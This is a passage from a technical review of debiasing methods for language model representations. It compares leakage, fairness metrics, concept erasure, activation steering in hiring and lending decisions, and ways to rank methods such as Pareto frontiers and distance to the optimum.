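loss(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(hᵢ·hₚ/τ) / Σ_q exp(hᵢ·h_q/τ) ]

The vectors h all have length 1, so the product hᵢ·hₚ is high when two vectors point the same way. P(i) contains the other texts in the batch with the same label as text i, q runs over all the other texts, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when texts with the same label have similar vectors. Shen and colleagues add it to the ordinary task loss twice, with opposite signs:

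total loss = task loss + α · contrastive loss for task labels − β · contrastive loss for groups

Training pulls happy tweets together but penalises the encoder for clustering tweets by dialect. The parity version compares groups across the whole batch, while the equal-opportunity version compares them only among texts with the same task label.

| Method | Moji: accuracy | Moji: fairness | Moji: leakage | Bios: accuracy | Bios: fairness | Bios: leakage |
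| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gate | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| EO-GLB | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Contrastive, parity | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
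| Contrastive, equal opportunity | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

On Moji, Gate has 100% leakage and a fairness score of 90.1. The parity version of the contrastive method reduces leakage to 54.2%, close to chance, but has a slightly lower fairness score, 88.1. FairBatch has the highest fairness score, 90.6, with about the same leakage as ordinary training. Balanced or reweighted training stops dialect from being a useful shortcut for predicting sentiment, but it can leave the dialect information in the vector.

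On the biographies, the method with the lowest leakage also has the lowest fairness score, 84.3. Ordinary training scores 85.1, and the difference is within the variation between runs, so a 22-point drop in leakage seems to have brought no gain in fairness. Part of the reason may be specific to contrastive learning. When Shen and colleagues reduced the task to two professions, the parity version was competitive on fairness, but with four, six or eight professions it improved fairness only slightly.

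Shen and colleagues also report that low leakage and fairness had a correlation of 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on the biographies. To calculate these correlations, they fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to the five runs of each method, grouped the methods into five families, such as the two contrastive ones, and drew 20,000 simulated points from each family.

These coefficients are weak evidence. The 100,000 simulated points contain no more information than the 40 training runs behind them, and runs of the same method mostly resemble one another, so there are only about eight independent data points. With eight points, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value exceeds about 0.71. The coefficients also depend on how they are calculated, as the eight pairs of averages in the table give 0.10 and −0.58. Shen and colleagues chose each method's settings by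 accuracy and fairness, without regard to leakage. The seven debiased models on Moji are therefore within 6.5 points of one another on fairness, which leaves little variation for leakage to explain.

The individual cases are better evidence. Gate shows that decisions can be fair even when leakage is total, and the contrastive results on the biographies show that a large reduction in leakage need not make decisions fairer. Similarly, in Han and colleagues' earlier experiment with diverse adversaries, the TPR gap shrank sharply while leakage from the last layer hardly changed. But none of the methods brought gender leakage on the biographies near its chance level of about 54%, so the test doesn't show how nearly complete erasure would affect fairness there.

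Research on other measures of bias inside models has reached similar conclusions. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 language models and found that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics don't necessarily correlate, even after corrections for noise and mismatched definitions.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, imagine a population of northerners, southerners, easterners and westerners in which southerners use the word "northern" as an insult and northerners never use it. A sentiment classifier learns that "northern" is negative. Removing that association makes the classifier worse on southerners' texts and no better on northerners' texts. The example concerns how a model represents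 words for a group, not leakage of an author's identity. But it illustrates more generally that changing what a model encodes about a group helps that group's members only if the encoding was affecting their results.

### What happens when someone retrains the classifier

A fair classifier built on a leaky representation may not stay fair. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, to predict professions from biographies, and debiased it by changing the training data. Subsampling discards biographies until each profession has as many women as men, oversampling repeats some biographies to reach the same balance, and scrubbing deletes names and gendered words. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on the original, unbalanced biographies.

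The table shows gender leakage as compression, the factor by which a probe shortens the description of the gender labels. The other columns give the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women, so a high value means the classifier's errors follow gender stereotypes.

| Training data | Compression | Correlation, original classifier | Correlation, retrained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
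| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling looked like the best method by far until the retraining, when the correlation rose from 0.32 back to 0.70. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial because most of the improvement was in the classifier rather than the encoder. In another experiment, they trained only a classifier on subsampled data, without changing RoBERTa. The correlation was just 0.15, although the vectors, and therefore the leakage, were the same as before.

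Oversampling made gender much easier to extract. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) cites a related finding by Mendelson and Belinkov that methods for countering misleading correlations in datasets increased the biased information in the representations.

Compression predicted the retrained classifier's behaviour better than the original's. It explained 5% of the variation in the stereotype correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards, which is still a modest share. After retraining, the scrubbed and subsampled encoders had nearly the same stereotype correlation, 0.71 and 0.70, although gender was much harder to extract from the scrubbed one.

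The link was much stronger in a second task, coreference resolution, in which a model must decide whether "she" refers to, for example, the physician or the secretary. Compression explained 82% of the variation in the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences before retraining, and 71% afterwards. The probe in this task predicted the stereotypical gender of a profession word rather than a person's gender, so it measured something much closer to the cause of the errors. How well leakage predicts unfairness therefore depends on what the probe is trained to predict, as well as on who trains the classifier and with what data.

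### Nearly complete erasure on the dialect tweets

The independence argument should work best when leakage is close to chance, and the newer nonlinear methods make it possible to test this. Akbari and colleagues measured the parity gap and the RMS TPR gap of sentiment classifiers trained on dialect tweets after erasure with Obliviator. Both gaps shrank with BERT's vectors and with DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's kept more sentiment accuracy at any given level of fairness.

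*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* repeated the test with its conditional autoencoder on BERT's vectors. At a parity gap of about 3 points, sentiment accuracy was roughly 69% with the autoencoder, 67% with the version of Obliviator that uses sentiment labels, and 60% with the version that doesn't. At an RMS TPR gap of about 4 points, the autoencoder reached roughly 70%. Obliviator without sentiment labels barely reached 60% at that gap, and the version with labels did not get the gap that low.

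Accuracy matters here because a classifier that gave every tweet the same label would have no gap of either kind. The autoencoder's classifiers were much more accurate than that, so erasure did make useful decisions fairer on these tweets. Independence does not guarantee the fall in the TPR gap, which presumably happened because much of the original gap came from classifiers using dialect as a cue. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) also reports less bias in deep classifiers after a projection that makes the groups' vectors hard to distinguish.

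Neither fairness test on the tweets included a method like FairBatch, which targets the decisions directly, so the results don't show that erasure is the best way to make a classifier fair.

Another experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* shows the risk of relying on a fixed gender classifier. After the autoencoder converted women's vectors, such a classifier labeled nearly all of them male, but an existing profession classifier still had an RMS TPR gap of 10.5 points on the converted BERT vectors and 11.0 points on the converted DeepSeek vectors. The paper's ethics statement accordingly describes erasure as "not a fairness guarantee".

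### Representations meant for any task

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proved that, in general, a regulator or data owner cannot clean a representation once and guarantee that every classifier later trained on it will be fair. Some researchers had hoped for this stronger guarantee.

Lechner and colleagues first show that a representation can't guarantee demographic parity when the population changes. If a classifier doesn't give everyone the same answer, some people in one group must get a "yes" and some in the other a "no". If a job advertisement attracted only these people, the parity gap would be 100 points. Even if the vectors were perfectly independent of gender in the original dataset, they may not be for a different set of applicants, because independence is a property of a population. Lechner and colleagues accept that a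 representation can guarantee parity when its designer knows the population and that population stays the same.

The second result concerns equalized odds, and it holds even if the population never changes. Suppose one employer wants to identify surgeons and another wants to identify managers, using the same vectors. To allow perfect accuracy on both tasks, the vectors must reveal who is a surgeon and who is a manager. Suppose also that half of the male surgeons are managers, but only a fifth of the female surgeons are. The first employer could accept only surgeons who are also managers, and so recognise 50% of the male surgeons but 20% of the female ones. Hiding who is a manager would prevent this but make the second task impossible.

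Lechner and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. If two tasks are neither the same nor exact opposites, and the groups' base rates differ in at least one of them, no representation can both allow perfect accuracy on the two tasks and guarantee equalized odds for every classifier.

The theorem covers every classifier, including one designed to discriminate. An employer who trains the most accurate surgeon classifier on these vectors would make no errors and so have no TPR gap. Lechner and colleagues therefore distinguish malicious users from users who only want accuracy. Extra information can never reduce the harm a malicious user could do, but it can make an accuracy-seeking user's decisions more or less fair, depending on what else the vector contains. The result rules out a universal guarantee but leaves open whether lower leakage helps with a known task and population, or reduces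 unfairness without eliminating it.

### Decisions by generative models

A generative language model can make a decision without a separately trained classifier. Given a résumé and a prompt, for example, it can generate "yes" or "no". Researchers can still change its internal vectors while it processes the text and measure how its answers change.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring by giving models the same résumés under names that suggested different races and genders, together with instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the groups' interview rates were almost equal. When the prompts also included details such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and the models consistently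 favoured black over white candidates and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap, for example, grew from 2 points to 11.

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks looked for directions in the model's vectors that correlate with race and gender. They computed the difference between the groups' average vectors on a separate synthetic dataset, rescaled it and normalised it to length 1. Then they edited every vector v at every token and in every layer:

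v′ = v − Σ (v·u − b) u

The sum runs over the race and gender directions u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along each direction. The edit moves every candidate to that midpoint, much as linear erasure does. In the four edited open-weight models, the gaps typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5.

The edit also worked when the résumé suggested race not by name but by mentioning an alumni group at a historically black or predominantly white university. The side effects were small for most models. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

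Karvonen and Marks changed only the vectors, so their experiment is stronger causal evidence than a correlation between methods. It shows that the directions they edited influenced the decisions. However, they don't report probe accuracy after the edit, so we can't tell from their results how far leakage fell. A nonlinear probe, and perhaps even a new linear one, might still recover race from the edited vectors. Their stated aim was to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to erase all trace of them.

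Two studies from 2026 found the opposite combination, in which a model's internal representations differ between demographic groups but its decisions do not. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* identified a direction that represents expertise. Moving a model's vectors along this direction changed how often the model hired candidates. The signals that influence hiring differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

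Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a white or a black applicant. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-sounding names and 27.13% of those with black-sounding names. Inside the model, the distance between the two groups' average vectors grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The distance was only about 1% of the vectors' length in both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of this growth probably reflects the vectors getting longer.

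Tripathy and Buckmann then added multiples of the difference to the vectors of 32 approved applications with white names. Adding the difference at 40 times its natural size in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Moving applications with black names in the opposite direction had little effect on the decisions. In Qwen2.5 14B, decisions about applications with black names were more sensitive than decisions about those with white names.

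The reversals show that the direction can affect decisions, but they came from adding 40 times the natural difference. At its natural size, the difference left approval rates equal. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But these vectors were much shorter, so adding the same multiple of them changed the model's representations less. A control vector of equal length would better test whether race in particular caused the reversals.

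The results from generative models resemble those from retrained classifiers. A model that makes equal decisions with one prompt, despite the information about race in its vectors, may make unequal decisions with a more detailed prompt. An audit therefore has to measure decisions with the prompts that people will use.

### Leakage as a measure of privacy

Leakage is still worth measuring for privacy, even though the evidence linking it to fairness is weak. Shen and colleagues call an attacker's recovery of author information a "related, but different problem" from unequal performance. On their Moji tweets, Gate made some of the fairest decisions, but anyone who obtained its vectors could use a probe to identify every tweet's dialect group. The parity version of the contrastive method was slightly less fair, but the same kind of probe did little better than guessing on its vectors.

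A company that discards the vectors after each decision could reasonably prefer Gate. A hospital that exports its vectors to a search index would have more reason to prefer the contrastive method. It would first need to try other kinds of probe, though, because Shen and colleagues used only one.

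## How are methods compared when none wins on both scores?

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls how strongly they act, such as the weight λ in adversarial training or the number of rounds in INLP. Researchers can train a model at several settings and plot accuracy against leakage to get the method's trade-off curve. If two methods' curves cross, one keeps more accuracy at high leakage and the other at low leakage, so the better choice depends on how much leakage someone can accept.

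### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition, in which the dominating result must be better on both. The results that no other result dominates form the Pareto frontier. Anyone who cares only about these two scores can ignore the other results.

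Several methods often remain after the dominated ones are ruled out, and which ones remain depends on whether accuracy is paired with leakage or fairness. Five of the Moji models from the previous section are an example. On accuracy and leakage, the parity version of the contrastive method dominates ordinary training, INLP and the diverse adversaries. It doesn't dominate Gate, which is 0.4 points more accurate, so Gate is on the frontier despite its 100% leakage. On accuracy and fairness, Gate dominates the contrastive model, and the frontier consists of Gate and the adversaries.

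Some methods have no strength setting. LEACE, for example, produces a single point, meaning one pair of accuracy and leakage scores, while INLP produces a new point after every round. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* therefore plots iterative methods as curves and one-shot methods as points. A point can be compared with a curve only at the same leakage or the same accuracy. If LEACE kept more accuracy than INLP at 90% leakage, that result would not apply at 60% leakage, which INLP might reach with more rounds but LEACE could not.

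Even a curve can have few points. The autoencoder's curve in the October 2026 comparison used four values of λ on BERT's biography vectors and only two on each of the tweet tasks. A reader has to guess the accuracy between those points by drawing a line.

### Distance to the optimum

Distance to the optimum (DTO) turns the two scores into one number, the straight-line distance from a result to the best conceivable result. With fairness as the second score, the optimum is usually 100% on both:

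DTO = √((100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²)

Gate, for example, falls 23.8 points short on accuracy and 9.9 on fairness, so its DTO is 25.8. With leakage as the second score and two groups of equal size, the optimum is 100% accuracy and 50% leakage:

DTO = √((100 − accuracy)² + (leakage − 50)²)

The contrastive model's accuracy is 24.2 points below the optimum and its leakage is 4.2 points above chance, which gives a distance to the optimum (DTO) of 24.6. The optimal leakage is chance level rather than 0%, because a score below chance also counts as a leak.

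| Model on Moji | DTO with fairness | DTO with leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | 25.8 | 55.4 |
| Diverse adversaries | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| Contrastive, parity | 26.9 | 24.6 |
| INLP | 30.3 | 45.4 |
| Ordinary training | 47.7 | 46.9 |

The fairness column comes from Shen and colleagues, and the leakage column is a new calculation from the accuracy and leakage they published. Gate ranks first in the fairness column but last in the leakage column, while the contrastive model moves from third to first.

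The new column ranks these particular models, not the best each method could do. Shen and colleagues selected settings by fairness DTO, so they would have passed over a λ that gave the adversaries lower leakage with little loss of accuracy.

A result that dominates another always has a smaller DTO, so the result with the smallest DTO is always on the frontier. But a result can have a smaller DTO than another without dominating it, if a large advantage on one score outweighs a disadvantage on the other. How much the advantage counts against the disadvantage depends on three choices.

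### Optimum, scale and weights

No model on Moji comes near 100% accuracy, so one could instead set the optimum at 76.2%, the best accuracy among the table's five models. The adversaries' fairness DTO is then 9.6 and Gate's is 9.9, which reverses their order. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, prove more generally that if two results are equally far from an optimum, raising the optimum's accuracy leaves the less accurate result further away. An optimum of 100% therefore favours accurate models more than a realistic optimum does.

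The scale matters because accuracy varies by only 3.9 points across these five models, while leakage varies by 45.8, so leakage almost entirely determines the second column. If we rescale both scores so that the best of the five models gets 0 and the worst gets 1, the contrastive model still comes first, with a distance of 0.10, followed by the adversaries with 0.56. But Gate is now third with 1.00, ahead of INLP with 1.03 and ordinary training with 1.24.

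Rescaling of this kind makes each model's score depend on the others in the comparison. In 2021, Shen and colleagues used a combined score with half the weight on accuracy, a quarter on the TPR gap and an eighth each on leakage from the last hidden layer and from the output, after dividing each component by the best value among the models. On the biographies, one version of their method had an accuracy of 56.6%, against 82.2% for ordinary training, but its combined score was higher, at 0.84 against 0.76. That version also had the best values for the gap and both kinds of leakage, so removing it from the comparison would raise INLP's score from 0.85 to about 0.89.

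Weights express how much one score matters relative to the other. With fairness as the second score and an optimum of 100%, the adversaries move ahead of Gate if the squared fairness distance counts at least five times as much as the squared accuracy distance, which is a moderate preference for fairness. With leakage as the second score, Gate moves ahead of the contrastive model only if accuracy counts about 130 times as much, which hardly any realistic preference would match. A paper can report these break-even weights to show how much its ranking depends on the weighting.

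### Seven ways to choose a setting

DTO compares individual models, so researchers must first choose one setting for each method. Han and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on Bias in Bios, with people divided into four groups by gender and by whether they came from a wealthy country. They compared INLP, a single adversary, the three diverse adversaries and the adversary that also receives the task label.

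They used seven rules to select models on the development data, then calculated each selected model's DTO on the test data, with fairness as the second score. In the table, "Ordinary" means the scores of a model without debiasing.

| Selection rule | INLP | One adversary | Diverse adversaries | Adversary with task label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
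| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness 5 points above ordinary | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness 10 points above ordinary | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy within 5 points of ordinary | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy within 10 points of ordinary | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

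Every method has the smallest DTO under at least one rule. INLP is best when researchers choose by accuracy alone, and the single adversary is best under the last rule. Researchers could therefore present any of the four methods as the best by choosing a different rule, without changing the models.

The two rules that use only one score are the least useful. Choosing by accuracy alone gave four models with nearly identical accuracy, between 81.3% and 81.5%, and fairness between 58.6% and 62.4%. Ordinary training already had a fairness of about 58%, so most of these models had very little debiasing. Choosing by fairness alone gave an INLP model with 100% fairness and 29.8% accuracy, which presumably predicted "professor" for everyone.

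Some of the winners also depend on using DTO as the final measure. The last rule selects for fairness, and the diverse adversaries had the highest test fairness, 67.0%. The single adversary had 64.5%, but its DTO was smaller because it was 4.9 points more accurate. Many of the margins are small compared with the variation between runs. In the first row, the two best methods differ by 1.0, while their accuracy and fairness had standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points.

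### The area under the trade-off curve

To avoid choosing a setting at all, Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under a method's whole Pareto frontier, in a plot of accuracy against fairness. A larger area is better. Equivalently, one can measure the area between the frontier and the optimum, where smaller is better. A line from the optimum to the frontier has a length equal to the DTO of the point it reaches. As the line sweeps through all angles θ from 0 to 90 degrees, it covers an area of:

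area = ½ ∫ DTO(θ)² dθ

The formula in the paper's appendix integrates DTO without squaring it, so it adds up distances and does not give an area. Describing the metric as the area under the frontier avoids this problem.

Unlike DTO, the area gives the same ranking whether the optimum is at 100% accuracy or at the best accuracy achieved, because moving the optimum changes every method's area by the same amount. The diverse adversaries scored 44.5, the adversary with the task label 44.0, the single adversary 43.6 and INLP 39.8. INLP is clearly last, but the order of the first two is uncertain because they differ by 0.5 points and the paper gives no margin of error for the areas. The paper also describes the adversary with the task label as better than the other methods under most conditions.

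The area covers the whole curve, including settings that nobody would use. Han and colleagues therefore also define a partial area, which covers only the region that meets a condition, such as accuracy above 49%, a minimum fairness or a maximum DTO. Researchers need to choose the condition before seeing the curves, because a different cut-off can favour a different method.

When leakage is used instead of a fairness score, the axis has to be reversed, and the best value is chance level. For two groups of equal size, protection can be defined as 100 − 2 · (leakage − 50), which is 0% when a probe is always right and 100% when it does no better than chance. The factor of 2 is a choice of scale, and it would double the weight of leakage in a DTO.

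In an invented example, the main task has two equally common labels, and an eraser has three settings:

| Accuracy | Leakage | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 76% | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 56% | 88% |

An all-zero vector gives full protection and 50% accuracy, so it completes the curve. For each level of protection, we take the highest accuracy that provides at least that much:

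area = 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.76 + 0.28 × 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.72

Suppose a stronger probe measures 80% leakage at the second setting and 70% at the third. Protection falls to 40% and 60%, and the area falls to 0.65, although the vectors are the same. A weak probe makes the area look larger, so a comparison is valid only if every method is tested with the same set of strong probes.

Leakage is more practical to measure than fairness when groups are small, because the TPR gap requires examples of every combination of profession and group, while leakage requires only enough people in each group. INLP's 29.8% model gives everyone the same label, so it has no TPR gap and its fairness should be 100%. It was 100% on the test data but 86.6% on the development data, probably because some combinations were missing there. Even the much larger training set included only about two female rappers from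 outside the wealthy countries.

### Choosing under a limit

People often have a requirement for one score and want the best result on the other. They can set a leakage limit and choose the most accurate model below it, or set a maximum loss of accuracy and choose the model with the least leakage within that limit.

When privacy is required, a limit on leakage is more suitable than a limit on accuracy loss, which doesn't guarantee any protection. On BERT's biography vectors, INLP reduced profession accuracy by 3.1 points and left gender leakage at 94.9%. The conditional autoencoder, after 200 passes through the data, reduced accuracy by 4.2 points and left leakage at 60.4%. A 4-point limit on accuracy loss would allow only INLP, even though its vectors still reveal almost everyone's gender, while a 65% limit on leakage would allow only the autoencoder. The results come from different papers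 and probes, but a 34-point difference in leakage is too large for that to change the comparison.

Limiting the loss of accuracy makes more sense when lower leakage is desirable but not required. For example, a hospital might want its diagnostic tool to reveal less about patients' race, but not if the tool would then miss more diagnoses.

The limit can come from the intended use. As the previous section explained, a parity gap can't exceed 10 points if the best possible probe is at most 55% accurate. Since measured leakage is only a lower bound, the limit should apply to the highest score from several probes, with a margin for sampling error. On 8,000 test tweets, a 95% interval extends about 1.1 points in each direction, so a model with 59.5% leakage doesn't reliably meet a 60% limit. If no setting meets the limit, the paper should report that no method is good enough, instead of raising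 the limit until one passes.

### Tuning and luck

Selecting results on the test data makes a method look better than it is. In 2021, Shen and colleagues plotted accuracy against leakage on the test set and marked each method's Pareto frontier there. Some points reach the frontier by luck. If 20 settings had the same true leakage and their measured scores varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest score would on average be about 1.9 points too low. To avoid this, researchers can find the frontier on development data and then plot the test scores of those settings. Shen and colleagues called a standard method of model selection "desperately needed in fairness research", and three of them later wrote *Fair Enough*.

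Unequal tuning causes a similar problem. Trying another setting can increase the area under a method's frontier but never reduce it, so a team that tries 50 settings of its own method and five of a competitor's will tend to find that its own is better. Methods without a strength setting are at a disadvantage for the same reason.

The tuning criterion also matters. *KINDER* (November 2026), a paper on fair representations whose datasets include Moji and Bias in Bios, selects its settings by usefulness on the validation data. This resembles the highest-accuracy rule above, which mostly selected models with little debiasing. Selecting settings this way is safest when the strength of debiasing is fixed in advance and only other settings, such as the learning rate, are tuned.

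Small differences in DTO mean little when there are few runs. On Moji, Gate leads the adversaries by 0.5, with five runs of each method. Judging from the published standard deviations, and assuming that accuracy and fairness vary independently, each method's DTO varies by about 0.6 between runs, so this lead could easily be due to chance. The contrastive model's lead of 13 points in the leakage column is too large to be easily explained by chance.

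Reporting only the best run adds a further bias, because the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* chose the run with the highest sum of accuracy minus leakage over the points of the curve, which weights accuracy and leakage equally. It also trained each leakage probe three times and used the highest score, which offsets some of the bias.

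### Rankings that change with the data

A method that comes first on one dataset may not do so on another version of the same dataset. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, tested eight debiasing methods while varying the training data and keeping the test data fixed. They mixed the original distribution P of task labels and groups with a balanced distribution Q:

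P′ = (1 − α)P + αQ

For example, women make up about 90% of the nurses in the original biographies. Their share falls to half when α is 1 and to 10% when α is 2, which reverses the stereotype.

On Moji, with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, most methods' results changed little with how strongly dialect predicted sentiment, but INLP and ordinary training gave results that varied with the skew. When 90% of the tweets were happy, EO-GLB and a simple reweighting of the training examples consistently had the best accuracy and DTO. On the biographies, the adversaries were among the best methods when only the gender balance within professions changed, but EO-GLB did better when the sizes of the professions changed too. FairBatch failed to run in the two most extreme cases because some groups were nearly empty.

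INLP came first in a third task, predicting a numerical score for how positive a Facebook post is, with a DTO of 31.7, compared with 33.7 for a single adversary and 39.5 without debiasing. The researchers suggest that a linear method suits such a small dataset, while the deeper methods overfit. They conclude that no method is best in general. They measured fairness and not leakage, so these experiments don't show whether leakage rankings change as much.

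Whether debiasing looks useful can also depend on the test data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, attribute part of the conflicting evidence to researchers having three different aims. Some want equal rates across groups, even if accuracy falls. Others want the highest accuracy for every group on data like the training data. The rest train on biased data and want high accuracy on data without the bias.

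Jones and colleagues prove that removing the attribute can't help achieve the second aim. Either the attribute helps to predict the label, and removing it loses useful information, or it doesn't help, and an ideal encoder would not have stored it. The second half of this argument is weaker in practice, because real encoders also store information that doesn't help to predict the label.

Their experiments used medical images, with 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. When the training and test data came from the same source, adversarial debiasing never clearly improved accuracy for either group. When the training data was biased and the test data was not, adversarial debiasing helped the disadvantaged group mainly where the attribute was easy to predict from the image and the bias affected how the disease looked in that group. In other cases, it usually made little difference or reduced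 accuracy. A method developed for one aim may therefore seem to fail in a paper with a different aim.

### A checklist for comparisons

Jones and colleagues suggest that machine learning may need standard protocols and reporting guidelines like those for clinical trials. *Fair Enough* offers a checklist for fairness metrics, which asks for the dataset's composition, the metric, and the way in which researchers combine it across groups and classes. For a comparison that includes leakage, a paper should report the balance of the data and the variation between runs, as for any leakage score, and also:

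- **Aim:** whether the purpose is privacy or fairer decisions, and any limit on leakage or accuracy loss, fixed before testing.

- **Tuning:** the settings tried for each method, with a similar budget for all of them, and the rule for choosing among them on development data.
- **Curves:** both test scores at every selected setting, with ordinary training and an all-zero vector as reference points.
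- **Probes:** which probes the researchers used, with the same set for every method.
- **Single-number scores:** the optimum, scale and weights, and whether other reasonable choices change the ranking.

- **Raw results:** for each group, a table of true against predicted labels. With 28 professions and two groups, that is 1,568 numbers, from which readers can calculate accuracy, TPR gaps and parity gaps for themselves.
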